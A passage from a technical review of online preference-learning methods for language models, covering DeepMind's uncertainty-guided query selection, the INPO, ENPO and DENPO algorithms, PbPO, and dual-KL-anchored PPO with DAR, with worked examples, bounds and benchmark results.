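For periodic training, the team collects responses with a "top-5" policy, which presumably draws each token from the five most likely. If online training does the same, the policy never samples the less likely tokens, and the nudge steadily lowers their probability. This could be useful because when an update lowers the probability of a token in a losing response, the freed probability goes to all the other tokens, including nonsensical ones that no comparison would penalise.

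**Clipping.** The team sums the gradients from a batch and shrinks the total if it is too large. Clipping can spoil the cancellation because it reduces rare, large pushes more than frequent, small ones. In the example with A and B, limiting every push to 0.5 would leave an average push of 0.04 towards A. The real effect should be weaker because the team clips the sum, not each response's contribution.

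The nudge cancels only on average, so any one batch leaves some noise. That noise could affect nonlinear training, but there is no obvious reason for it to help.

### The same constant in off-policy training

The closest theory comes from research on off-policy training, where the samples come from a source other than the current policy. In REINFORCE, adding ε to the signal is the same as lowering the baseline, the amount subtracted from the reward, by ε. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that when the samples come from a fixed source, the result changes sharply as the baseline reaches the source's average reward. If the baseline is below that average, the policy improves on the source and keeps some variety. If it is exactly at the average, the policy generally collapses onto a single response. If it is above the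 average, the outcome depends on where the policy started and can be worse than the source.

Without a nudge, the DeepMind rule is exactly at this threshold, because the signals for the two orders of a pair, p − ½ and ½ − p, average to zero. Any positive ε moves it to the safe side. Suppose training used the same two responses repeatedly with no anchor, and the reward model predicted a 52% chance that one would be preferred. Without a nudge, the policy would end up always producing that response. With ε = 0.05, it would settle at producing that response 70% of the time and the other 30%, but the weaker response would still disappear once the predicted preference reached 55%. By this analysis, the nudge preserves variety among responses of nearly equal quality.

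The theorem does not apply directly, since the DeepMind policy draws new samples for every batch. Arnal and colleagues used much older samples in their main experiments, which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math problems and refreshed the sampling policy only every 250 steps. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers −1. All seven runs with the baseline at the average reward collapsed, while lowering it by 0.1 kept training stable. Relative to the range of the signal, that shift is the same size as ε = 0.05. Lowering the baseline further tended to reduce training accuracy, so a larger nudge would not necessarily be better.

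*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also found the 0.1 shift effective, using a smaller Qwen model and additional kinds of off-policy data.

The tests in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* used school mathematics problems, so neither set of experiments involved human preferences.

Other work suggests why training against bad responses needs to be limited. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) found that plain REINFORCE got substantially worse as the samples became more off-policy, and identified negatively rewarded responses as the main hazard. *BAPO* (2025) found a similar problem at the level of single tokens. Including more low-probability tokens with negative signals in the update hurt performance and sped up entropy collapse, while including more with positive signals improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy. Abdolmaleki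 and colleagues found that a policy could learn from rejected responses alone only under a strong enough KL penalty, whereas learning from preferred responses was stable at every penalty they tried.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, interpret the lowered baseline as pessimism. With off-policy samples and a KL penalty, lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a likelihood term that pulls the policy towards the responses in the data. They prove that the data then need to cover only a good policy, not every policy the learner might consider. In their theorem, the amount by which the baseline is lowered shrinks like 1/√n as the number of prompts n grows, whereas the DeepMind team describes a constant amount.

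The nudge therefore has the opposite sign to XPO's likelihood term and the same sign as ENPO's. The DeepMind method can use a cautious policy update because it explores through its choice of queries.

### Finding out what the reward model does not know

An ordinary reward model gives no indication of how much evidence supports its scores. The team replaces it with an epistemic neural network, which gives many plausible scores. The large language model at its core is shared, and 101 scoring functions sit on top:

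- The main scorer, a small network with two hidden layers, supplies the rewards for training the policy.
- Each of the other 100 scorers adds two more small networks to the main score. One has random weights that never change, called a prior network. The other, called a differential network, learns from the choices.

The fixed random networks make the 100 scorers disagree at the start. Each differential network learns to correct its scorer's predictions on the comparisons collected so far, so the scorers come to agree on those and on similar responses. The random differences remain on unfamiliar responses. Training the differential networks doesn't change the shared model, and the team says the extra parameters make up well under 5% of the total.

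For each prompt, the algorithm considers all 120 pairs among the sixteen responses. Each of the 100 scorers predicts the probability that one response beats the other, and the algorithm sends the annotator the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.

The variance across the scorers' predictions helps distinguish a lack of knowledge from a real toss-up. If all 100 scorers predict 50%, the variance is zero, and the model would learn little from another label. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

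In one of the team's examples, the task is to classify a comment about water intake as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", and choosing between them reveals something about the correct answer.

This method addresses uninformative pairs but only partly addresses missing responses, because it selects from what the policy already produces. If the policy gives the best response a probability of 1 in 10,000, drawing sixteen samples instead of two raises the chance of including it from 0.02% to 0.16%. This eightfold improvement does not remove the exponential difficulty that Xie and colleagues proved for passive exploration.

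### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

With information-directed exploration, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach a win rate that offline training needed more than 200,000 to match. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the work in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, periodic and plain online training also beat the offline method but did not match information-directed exploration.

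The tenfold figure measures the combined effect of a continually updated policy, a reward model that labels extra pairs, the nudge and the choice of queries. The contribution of query choice is measured by the difference between the online and information-directed algorithms, but their reward models also differ. The information-directed reward model has a main scorer with two hidden layers, while the other algorithms use a single linear layer. A run with random queries and the larger scorer would have isolated the effect of query choice.

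The team also projects that a million choices with their method would match a billion offline, a 1,000-fold gain. Nobody ran either experiment. The projection comes from fitting the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm's win rate w after n choices, where a and b are fitted constants. The offline curve has to stretch from about 200,000 choices to a billion, a factor of 5,000, and small errors grow over that distance. Holding the offline win rate at 200,000 choices fixed, an exponent b that is 10% higher would reduce the gain to about 460-fold, and one that is 10% lower would raise it to about 2,600-fold.

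The formula also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. Offline training may level off well below that, because its responses all come from the starting policy. In that case offline training would not match the online policy with any number of labels, and the ratio would be meaningless. The measured result is a better guide to how many labels a developer might save.

### Does choosing the pair help elsewhere?

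In the earlier *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) also used an epistemic neural network to choose queries and needed far fewer of them. Their best method, double Thompson sampling, picks the responses that score highest under randomly drawn versions of the reward model.

*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) extended the idea to the choice of prompts. It generates twenty responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of reward models votes for the best. If the votes are split, the annotator labels a pair of responses. If the models largely agree, the ensemble supplies the label. These synthetic labels train only the policy, so that the ensemble is never trained on its own predictions.

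On models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, with three runs each, AERO reached higher win rates than online DPO and COPO for the same number of queries. It had a smaller lead over SEA, an earlier method that selects pairs in a similar way but requires a label for every prompt. These results support the whole uncertainty-guided training method more strongly than they support routing by prompt. A reward model again provided both the labels and the win-rate judgments.

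AERO also discards pairs for which its reward models' predictions are close to 50%, using a cut-off on their average entropy. This can remove useful disagreements. If half the models predict a 30% chance that the first response is better and half predict 70%, each prediction is uncertain enough for the filter to reject the pair, even though the models disagree about which response is better.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* is much less favourable to active selection, which gave little or no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs across several models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each cycle of queries and updates also took about twenty times as long. But the paper's selection rule is almost the reverse of DeepMind's. It chooses the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward, which are the pairs whose outcomes the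 model predicts most confidently. The study is therefore only weak evidence against choosing pairs by disagreement, although it is good evidence against the rule it tested.

Active selection did make training more stable in one fragile case. When the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for harmlessness using random pairs, its average score on standard benchmarks changed by −9.6 ± 15.9 points because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the score changed by +0.1 ± 0.4 points.

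### What simulated raters leave out

The DeepMind results depend on one simulator that both supplies the labels and judges the final policy, as the reward model did in SE-POPO's win-rate tests. *Random Is Hard to Beat* shows that such win rates can mislead when the judge is weak. Some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by over 10 points. A simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro should be much harder to exploit, but win rates from a separate judge, or from people, would be more convincing.

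Human raters would also behave differently. Their pooled preferences can be cyclic, and disagreement between people could lead to poorly chosen queries if the scorers treat it as missing knowledge. Training would also have to wait for 64 human answers after each of the roughly 310 batches needed to reach 20,000 choices.

Outside researchers cannot easily check any of this, because the paper omits details needed to reproduce the work, including the value of ε, and the simulator is not public. A useful replication could use a different simulator to train a small open model with several values of ε, with and without selected pairs, and track entropy alongside the win rate. If the nudge works through selection, most of its benefit should vanish when every pair is chosen at random.

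## ENPO: a cautious learner with a separate explorer

The DeepMind method chooses its queries from responses that the policy already produces, so it helps little when the best response almost never appears. In June 2026, Nan and colleagues published ENPO (exploratory Nash preference optimisation), which addresses this problem by using two policies. It trains the learner, the policy that a developer would deploy, in deliberately cautious steps. A separate policy, the explorer, supplies responses on which the learner could still be badly wrong.

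ENPO is designed for general preferences, so it aims for the Nash equilibrium of the KL-penalised game. Exploration is harder here than under Bradley–Terry because the learner has to do well against every opponent, including those whose responses have never appeared in the data, rather than just find one high-reward response.

### INPO: mirror descent from single labels

ENPO extends iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO), a practical form of mirror descent. An exact mirror-descent step needs P(y ≻ πₜ), the rate at which response y beats the current policy, and estimating that rate for even one response takes many comparisons. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024, a different team from SELM's) introduces a loss that needs only one label per pair of responses.

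Comparing two responses removes the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Define

h(π; y, y′) = log(π(y)/π(y′)) − ηβ · log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) − (1 − ηβ) · log(πₜ(y)/πₜ(y′)),

where η is the step size. The exact next policy makes h equal to η · [P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ)] for every pair. INPO draws both responses from πₜ, asks which is better, and minimises

E[(h(π; y⁺, y⁻) − η/2)²].

This is IPO's squared loss with an anchor that moves part of the way with the policy. Every label pulls h towards η/2 in the winner's favour, however narrow the win. The loss still recovers the win rates, because each response is compared with many others and the least-squares compromise is its average win rate. In the rock-paper-scissors group with a uniform policy, the labels pull y₁ above y₂, y₂ above y₃ and y₃ above y₁ by equal amounts. No policy can satisfy all three, so the least-squares compromise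 leaves the responses level, as exact mirror descent would.

The averaging works only if both responses are ordinary samples from πₜ. In their experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues drew eight responses per prompt, ran a small tournament among them and trained on the best and worst. After three rounds on a Llama 3 model, INPO scored 42.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 28.5 for iterative DPO with the same preference model. With labels from a Bradley–Terry reward model, the scores were 37.6 and 28.3, so most of INPO's advantage does not depend on cyclic preferences. Removing the pull towards the reference policy lowered the score by only about a point.

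They also proved that both the latest policy and the average policy converge to the equilibrium under the exact update. The proof assumes known win rates, and they left for later work the question of how many comparisons INPO needs.

### How many samples INPO may need

Nan and colleagues give a lower bound using an example with one prompt and three responses. Response a always beats b, b always beats c, and a and c are tied. The reference policy assigns probability ε = e^(−1/(4β)) to each of a and c, and the remaining probability to b.

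As in the proof for passive online DPO, the learner keeps the reference policy for as long as every sampled response is b, because such pairs carry no information. If INPO draws n pairs per round and

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ it makes no progress in any of the first T rounds, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

The lack of progress leaves a large duality gap. A challenger that always answers *a* beats the reference policy almost every time and incurs a KL penalty of β · log(1/ε) = 1/4, so its payoff is about 3/4 and the duality gap is about 1/2. The paper's own proof establishes a smaller gap, which shrinks with β.

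With δ = 0.1, the condition gives these numbers:

| β | Reference probability of a | Pairs covered by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.67% | 3 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 270,000 | 6,700 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 72 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 0.0025 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ | 7 × 10⁴¹ |

The last row is the default setting in the experiments. The largest step size was paired with an even smaller β of 0.000625. The scale of the rewards can't explain these values, as it could for DPO, because win rates always lie between 0 and 1. A full INPO run generated 480,000 responses, so the experiments are well within the region the bound covers.

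That does not mean INPO should have failed in them. The example changes with β, and at 0.0025 its good response is so rare that sampling would not find it. The bound shows only that such problems exist, and ordinary prompts may not resemble them. INPO raised the model's Arena-Hard score from 36.4 to 50.8 at this setting, so the model could still improve a lot by learning from responses it was able to sample.

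### One round of ENPO

ENPO changes both the data and the update. In round t, it does the following:

1. **Collect data.** Draw t pairs, each with one response from an earlier learner and one from the latest explorer, and add them to the pairs from previous rounds. Then have the annotator compare every response in the collection with fresh responses from the current learner πₜ₋₁, to estimate its win rate.
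2. **Update the learner.** Choose the policy πₜ that minimises L(π) − ρ · Σ log π(ỹ), where the sum runs over a separate batch of fresh responses ỹ from πₜ₋₁, and ρ is a weight.
3. **Choose the next explorer.** Search the allowed policies for the one whose responses would best expose an undetected error in πₜ.

In step 2, L(π) is the squared difference between h and its mirror-descent target, now computed from estimated win rates with πₜ₋₁ as the current policy. The two members of a pair are points where the update must be correct, and the annotator never compares them with each other.

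The search in step 3 considers every alternative policy π′ that the learner might be confusing with πₜ. Let g(y) = log(πₜ(y)/π′(y)) be their disagreement about a response. ENPO picks the explorer π̂, together with the alternative π′, that maximises

(E[g(y)] − E[g(ŷ)])² / (c + Σ (g(yᵢ) − g(yᵢ′))²),

where y comes from πₜ₋₁, ŷ comes from π̂, c is a constant, and the sum runs over the past pairs, averaged within each round. The denominator is small when πₜ and π′ agree on everything collected so far. The numerator is large when they disagree about what the explorer would produce.

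In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the reference policy gave them 70%, 29% and 1%, no early pair contained C, and the next policy cut C to 0.02%. An alternative policy that gives C 83% has the same ratio between A and B, so it fits the past pairs equally well. If such a policy is among those allowed, using it as the explorer scores about 7,000 times higher than sampling from the learner again. A pair containing C and either A or B adds about 100 to the denominator, which sharply reduces the incentive to keep testing C.

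ENPO finds C by searching through policies rather than waiting for the learner to produce it by chance. This avoids INPO's exponential delay, but it requires an exact search that nobody can carry out over the weights of a language model.

### The likelihood term as a KL penalty

The added term in step 2, which has the opposite sign to XPO's, turns out to be a penalty for leaving the previous policy. Averaged over responses from πₜ₋₁,

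−E[log π(y)] = E[log(πₜ₋₁(y)/π(y))] − E[log πₜ₋₁(y)] = KL(πₜ₋₁ ‖ π) + constant.

The constant is the previous policy's entropy, which the new policy cannot change. With a finite batch, the equality holds only on average, and the term also favours the responses that happened to be drawn.

ENPO reverses the direction of the KL penalty in ordinary mirror descent, KL(π ‖ πₜ₋₁), which averages over the new policy's responses. Suppose the previous policy split its probability evenly between two responses. If the new policy splits it 99/1, the ordinary penalty is 0.64 and ENPO's is 1.61. As the second response's probability approaches zero, the ordinary penalty levels off at 0.69, while ENPO's grows without limit. ENPO's penalty therefore discourages the policy from dropping a response altogether, which should slow entropy collapse.

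DeepMind's nudge also reinforces whatever the policy produces, but a nudge on fresh, unselected samples from the current policy cancels out on average. ENPO's term also cancels at the first gradient step, when the new policy still equals the old one. After that, the batch stays fixed while the policy moves, so the term pulls the policy back toward the old one.

### Caution in the learner, optimism in the sampler

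An identity in the proof shows why ENPO needs both parts. Let q be the exact mirror-descent step from πₜ₋₁, and let ν be any policy that the learner will be judged against, such as the equilibrium. Then

KL(ν ‖ πₜ) − KL(ν ‖ q) = E[log q(y) − log πₜ(y)] + E[Δ(y, y′)],

where y comes from πₜ₋₁, y′ comes from ν, and Δ(y, y′) = log(πₜ(y)/q(y)) − log(πₜ(y′)/q(y′)).

The left side is the extra distance from ν caused by an inexact update. The first average on the right is positive when the learner makes its previous responses less likely than the exact step would. The likelihood term counteracts this. XPO's identity contains the log-probability of the baseline responses with the opposite sign, so XPO lowers that probability while ENPO raises it.

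The second average measures errors on ν's responses. Nobody knows in advance which ν will matter, and more data from the learner's own responses may not reduce these errors. The explorer controls them by collecting pairs where they could be largest.

This arrangement keeps optimism out of the deployed policy. In XPO, the same policy has to explore and perform well, so an excessive bonus harms both exploration and performance. If ENPO's explorer samples a useless response, it wastes comparisons but doesn't directly make the learner more likely to produce that response.

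### The guarantee and its cost

The main theorem bounds the regret of the best policy among the learners and their average. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a constant for the allowed log-ratios, the bound for small β is of order

√(S · T)/β²,

where S measures how often the explorer can keep finding new errors. S is at most a coverage coefficient for pairs of responses, apart from a logarithmic factor, and that coefficient is at most the square of XPO's C_cov. The dependence on β is polynomial, so ENPO removes INPO's exponential factor without fitting a separate preference model or solving for an equilibrium.

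ENPO's theorem makes a strong assumption about the set of allowed policies. For every policy in the set that isn't already very close to the equilibrium, the set must also contain the policy produced by an exact mirror-descent step from it. XPO's theorem instead requires the set to contain the optimal policy. ENPO's theorem also requires the set to be finite and limits the log-ratio between any two members to V/β, for a constant V of at least 1.

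The number of comparisons is a more practical obstacle. By round t, the collection contains t(t + 1) responses, and ENPO compares each with t new responses from the learner. Round 100 takes about a million comparisons, and the first 100 rounds take 26 million in total. Over T rounds, the total grows like T⁴ and the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, so cutting the shortfall tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds and 100 million times as many comparisons. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimise the batch size and expect that better sampling could reduce it.

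The constants are also large. At β = 0.1, with S and V at their minimum of 1, the bound becomes useful only after about 10¹² rounds. The theorem is evidence that this kind of update can avoid the exponential factor, but it can't be used to estimate how many labels a developer would need.

### BENPO: fewer comparisons, harder computation

A second algorithm, BENPO (bonus-explorer ENPO), needs only one comparison per round. It fits a table of win probabilities to all the comparisons, computes that table's Nash equilibrium and draws a response from it. It then searches for the response whose chance of winning against that draw is most uncertain, and asks the annotator to compare the two.

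BENPO's regret is of order d · log(T|𝒫|/δ)/β, where |𝒫| is the number of candidate preference functions and d is their eluder coefficient. This coefficient is related to the eluder dimension and can grow with log T. Greedy sampling has a similar logarithmic rate, but its constant is exponential in 1/β. At β = 0.05, the corresponding constant in BENPO's proof is about 640.

The learner in BENPO uses its estimates directly, without a likelihood term, and only the choice of opponent is optimistic. Efficient learning therefore does not always require caution. ENPO uses caution to stabilize its approximate mirror-descent steps, whereas BENPO solves the whole game again each round. That computation and the search over every possible response make BENPO impractical for a language model.

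### PbPO: the same division under Bradley–Terry

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) also separates the learner from the explorer, but assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and rewards that are linear in known features. Its method, PbPO, compares responses from the previous learner with responses from an "enhancer" policy, which is chosen to make the difference between their features as poorly covered by the data as possible. The learner then maximises its improvement over the previous policy under the least favourable reward function that fits the data.

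PbPO's regret grows like d√T, where d is now the number of features, times a factor that can grow exponentially with the reward range. SE-POPO removes this factor. PbPO's regret counts only reward, while ENPO's also includes a KL penalty.

The paper includes an ablation that the ENPO paper lacks. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, removing the enhancer lowered final accuracy on four benchmarks, and replacing the cautious learner with ordinary reward-model training lowered it considerably more. This suggests that most of the gain came from caution, at least with PbPO's learner. Jia calls the cautious step "reward-aware exploration", but choosing the worst plausible reward is usually called pessimism.

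PbPO averaged 57.1% across five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks after 300 rounds, compared with 50.8% for online DPO. With a Qwen2 model, PbPO averaged 71.8% and online DPO 67.2%. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels, and the benchmarks measured correct answers, so these results are not directly comparable with the chat scores for ENPO.

### DENPO and its simplified explorer

For language models, Nan and colleagues use DENPO (direct ENPO). The learner takes ordinary gradient steps on the squared loss plus the likelihood term. The explorer's objective becomes

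E[log πₜ(y) − log πₜ₋₁(y)] − b · KL(π̂ ‖ πₜ₋₁),

where y comes from the explorer π̂ and b sets how closely it stays to the previous learner. In practice, DENPO trains the explorer with a DPO-style loss, treating as the winner whichever response in a stored pair the learner's last update raised more. This takes no new labels.

The simplification removes the search for untested responses. The objective has the same form as the KL-regularised objective, with the learner's latest change as the reward, so its exact solution is

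π̂(y) ∝ πₜ₋₁(y) · (πₜ(y)/πₜ₋₁(y))^(1/b).

At b = 1, the explorer equals the learner. At smaller b, it goes further in the direction the learner has just moved. The formula does not include which responses the annotator has already judged.

In the example with the missing C, the learner has just cut C from 1% to 0.02%. With b = 0.5, DENPO's explorer would produce C about once in 640,000 responses, and no value of b would bring C back above 1%. ENPO's explorer would have targeted C directly. DENPO's explorer may still be useful because it tests where the current update leads before the learner gets there, but ENPO's guarantee does not apply to it.

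### The step-size experiment

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds, using 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round. They ran each setting three times and tried four step sizes for INPO and DENPO. A reward model supplied the training preferences and GPT models judged the results, so a policy could not raise its test scores just by exploiting the reward model. The AlpacaEval 2 results below use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

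| Step size η | β | Arena-Hard: INPO | DENPO | AlpacaEval 2: INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 (default) | 0.0025 | 50.8 ± 1.9 | 50.7 ± 2.1 | 45.8 ± 0.5 | 44.3 ± 0.8 |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 48.6 ± 2.0 | 53.1 ± 2.2 | 44.2 ± 1.8 | 45.5 ± 0.9 |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 38.7 ± 2.4 | 51.4 ± 3.0 | 39.6 ± 1.8 | 47.5 ± 2.1 |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 17.7 ± 5.4 | 55.1 ± 2.2 | 26.8 ± 1.6 | 47.9 ± 1.5 |

The starting model scored 36.4 on Arena-Hard and 28.6 on AlpacaEval 2. XPO reached 45.3 and 40.8, but the paper reports only one setting for it.

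At the default step size, INPO matches DENPO on Arena-Hard and scores slightly higher on AlpacaEval 2. As the step size grows, INPO gets worse until it falls below its starting model in every run and on all four of the paper's measures. DENPO stays well above the starting model at every step size tested and does best at the largest. The 37-point difference on Arena-Hard is far larger than the variation between runs, so DENPO's tolerance of large steps is a solid finding for this setup.

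With each method at its best setting, the advantage shrinks to 4.3 points on Arena-Hard, 2.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.05 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. Each method's best result came at an end of the range of step sizes tried. INPO did best at the smallest step, so an even smaller one might have helped it, and nobody has found the step size at which DENPO breaks down.

The theory did not predict this pattern. For β = 0.0025, the theorem's step size is about 0.005, and the default, η = 133, is about 27,000 times larger. With that default, if one response beats the current policy 10 percentage points more often than another, a single round should multiply its odds relative to the other by about 600,000. Training stops long before reaching such targets, so η acts more as a measure of how strongly each pair influences the update than as the length of a completed mirror-descent step.

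The experiment also does not test cyclic preferences, because one reward model scored all the responses. Because β falls as the step size increases, INPO's decline is not purely an effect of step size, although both methods had the same β values.

### Could sampling and filtering explain the difference?

INPO and DENPO also train on different pairs. INPO generates eight responses per prompt, keeps the best and worst, then discards the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps. DENPO uses two candidates without selecting them by reward, compares both with the same four responses from the current policy, and keeps every prompt.

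This gives the same η a different meaning in the two methods. INPO's target for h is always η/2, while DENPO's is η times the difference between the candidates' win rates against the four comparison responses. If the candidates are typical of the current policy and every comparison follows the reward model's ranking, DENPO's target averages η/3 and is zero for a third of the pairs.

INPO's targets are then about one and a half times as large, which is too small a difference to account for the result. DENPO at eight times the default step would correspond to INPO at a little over five times, and INPO had already dropped to 38.7 on Arena-Hard at four times.

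Selection by reward is harder to rule out. The reward model is more likely to overrate the highest-scoring of eight responses than a random one, and a large step would then amplify the error. DENPO's unselected pairs and graded targets would reduce this problem even without a likelihood term or an explorer. Running INPO on DENPO's pairs would test this directly, but the paper reports no such run.

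The paper also has no ablation that separates the stabilising term from the explorer, and it doesn't give the weight of either. The weight of the likelihood term matters because, at the largest step size, a typical DENPO pair initially pushes the two log-probabilities apart with a force of about 700. A likelihood term with a weight of 1 per response would have little effect against that force, but one with a weight in the hundreds could be the main reason for DENPO's stability.

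The timing of the gains is weak evidence that the explorer helps. In the algorithm as written, the starting model generates both responses in each first-round pair, and the explorer first affects the data in round 2. DENPO at its largest step trailed INPO at its default on AlpacaEval 2 after round 1, then led on all four measures after rounds 2 and 3. Better data from the explorer would produce this pattern, but so would a large, stable step whose benefits take more than one round to appear.

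### Comparisons at equal cost

DENPO trains two policies, so it used more computation than INPO or XPO for the same number of rounds. Each round took 15.9 GPU-hours, compared with 7.2 for INPO and 12.5 for XPO. DENPO used fewer labels than INPO, with eight comparisons per prompt instead of ten.

DENPO scored slightly higher than INPO with about half as many labels. After two rounds at its largest step, DENPO scored 53.0 on Arena-Hard with 320,000 comparisons, while INPO scored 50.8 after three rounds with 600,000. On AlpacaEval 2, DENPO scored 46.9 and INPO scored 45.8. These are averages over three runs, and DENPO's leads are about the size of the variation between runs, so the evidence that it needs fewer labels is stronger than the evidence that it improves quality.

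To compare the methods at similar compute, Nan and colleagues continued one INPO run at the default step size to six rounds. This took 45.9 GPU-hours, close to the 47.9 that DENPO used for three rounds. INPO's best checkpoint scored 51.8 on Arena-Hard and 45.2 on AlpacaEval 2, against DENPO's 54.0 and 46.5, and the two tied on MT-Bench. With a single run of each, leads of one or two points could be noise. INPO got worse after that checkpoint and finished at 33.8 on Arena-Hard.

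INPO's policy got worse in that test, even at the step size that had worked best. After three more rounds, it scored below the starting model on Arena-Hard and level with it on MT-Bench, though still well above it on AlpacaEval 2 (37.8 against 28.6). Nobody has run DENPO for six rounds to see whether it declines too.

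## Fixed, moving and combined anchors for the policy update

ENPO pulls each new policy towards the previous one, while standard DPO pulls every policy towards the original reference policy. Developers of any online method must choose whether to anchor updates to the original model, the latest one or a combination. DeepMind's compromise is to anchor to a moving average of past policies, which follows the current policy with a delay.

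A fixed anchor limits drift over the whole run, but it also limits how often the policy can produce responses that are rare under the reference policy. A moving anchor limits only the size of each step, so the policy can keep improving, but a mistake in one round becomes part of the anchor for the next.

Both effects appear in the example with responses A, B and C, which have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%. Suppose β = 0.2 and the learner solves each round exactly. In one case it knows all three rewards. In the other, C has never appeared in a comparison, and the learner keeps rating it level with A. After three rounds, C has these probabilities:

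| Anchor | C rated correctly | C wrongly rated level with A |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 83.4% | 1 in 4,400 |
| Equal mix of reference and latest policy | 99.5% | 1 in 183,000 |
| Latest policy | 99.999% | 1 in 95 million |

Moving the anchor helps if the fitted rewards are right and makes the error much harder to correct if they are wrong.

### Two restraints in the same update

Many RLHF systems already use both a fixed and a moving anchor. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, combines the KL penalty towards the reference policy with a clip around the latest policy. The clip removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one batch.

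He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that these restraints increasingly conflict. Each new policy has to stay close to both the original model and the latest policy, and the region close to both shrinks as the distance between them grows. Training then can't reach a good policy outside that region, even if the step towards it would be safe.

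The argument is weaker for PPO as developers run it. The clip moves with the policy, so it limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually get from where it started. The KL penalty doesn't strictly limit that distance either, since a large enough reward can outweigh it.

He and colleagues tested the idea by adding a second KL penalty, towards the latest policy, to PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for helpfulness and used a larger Qwen2 model to score the responses and judge the results. Standard PPO beat the starting model in 80.9% of comparisons. The version with two penalties won 88.4% without the clip and 90.4% with it.

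However, the new versions also had a much weaker pull towards the reference policy (the original model), with KL weights of 0.006 and 0.009 compared with 0.03 in standard PPO. They used three times the learning rate and made one pass over each batch instead of four. The gains therefore can't be credited to the second penalty alone.

### Why two KL penalties make one geometric mixture

The combined objective is

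E[r(x, y)] − β · [α · KL(π ‖ πₜ) + (1 − α) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)],

where α is the share of the anchor that follows the latest policy πₜ. He and colleagues define α as the share on the reference policy, so their 0.1 becomes 0.9 in this notation. They also subtract the current policy's average reward for each prompt, which doesn't change the solution.

Both KL terms average over responses from π, so they combine into one expression. Leaving out the prompt, the bracket equals

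E[log π(y) − α log πₜ(y) − (1 − α) log π_ref(y)] = KL(π ‖ m) − log c,

where m(y) = πₜ(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) / c, and c makes the probabilities of m sum to one. Since c does not depend on π, the two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty towards m, the geometric mixture of the two policies.

Suppose the latest policy is the exact optimum at β = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The mixture multiplies each response's two probabilities, takes the square root and rescales the results:

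| Response | Reference policy | Latest policy | Square root of product | Geometric mixture | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.27% | 0.043 | 12.2% | 35.1% |
| B | 29% | 16.3% | 0.217 | 61.8% | 22.7% |
| C | 1% | 83.4% | 0.091 | 26.0% | 42.2% |

An ordinary average favours A and C, each of which is very likely under one policy, whereas the geometric mixture favours B, which is reasonably likely under both. The mixture is also exactly the optimal policy for β = 0.4, so it lies on the path between the reference policy and the latest one.

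This is the same partly moving reference as in the iterated IPO map, so its long-run pull towards the original model is β(1 − α). The map's theorems show that the policy can oscillate or collapse when an anchor follows it too closely.

The combined anchor lets the policy move further towards good responses it has already sampled, but gives it no incentive to try untested ones. In the opening example, it made the neglected C rarer. He and colleagues nonetheless describe it as enabling exploration beyond what the reference policy supports.

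### DAR: a weighted supervised loss

The exact solution to the combined objective is

π⋆(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(A(y)/β),

where A(y) is the advantage, the response's reward minus the current policy's average. He and colleagues' method, dual-regularised advantage regression (DAR), trains the next policy to imitate π⋆. The samples come from πₜ, so each one needs the weight π⋆(y)/πₜ(y). Leaving out a constant for each prompt, DAR maximises

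E[w(y) · log π(y)], with w(y) = (π_ref(y)/πₜ(y))^(1−α) · exp(A(y)/β).

This is ordinary supervised training on the model's own responses, with more weight on those that scored well and less on those that have become much more likely than they were originally. No weight is negative, so the loss never directly lowers a response's probability.

DAR samples four responses per prompt from the policy, subtracts their average reward, normalises the resulting advantages across the batch and caps each response's weight in the loss at 20. With the main experiments' settings of α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap, while one 0.15 below average gets a weight of 0.05. The policy therefore learns to imitate all the above-average responses almost equally and learns little from the rest.

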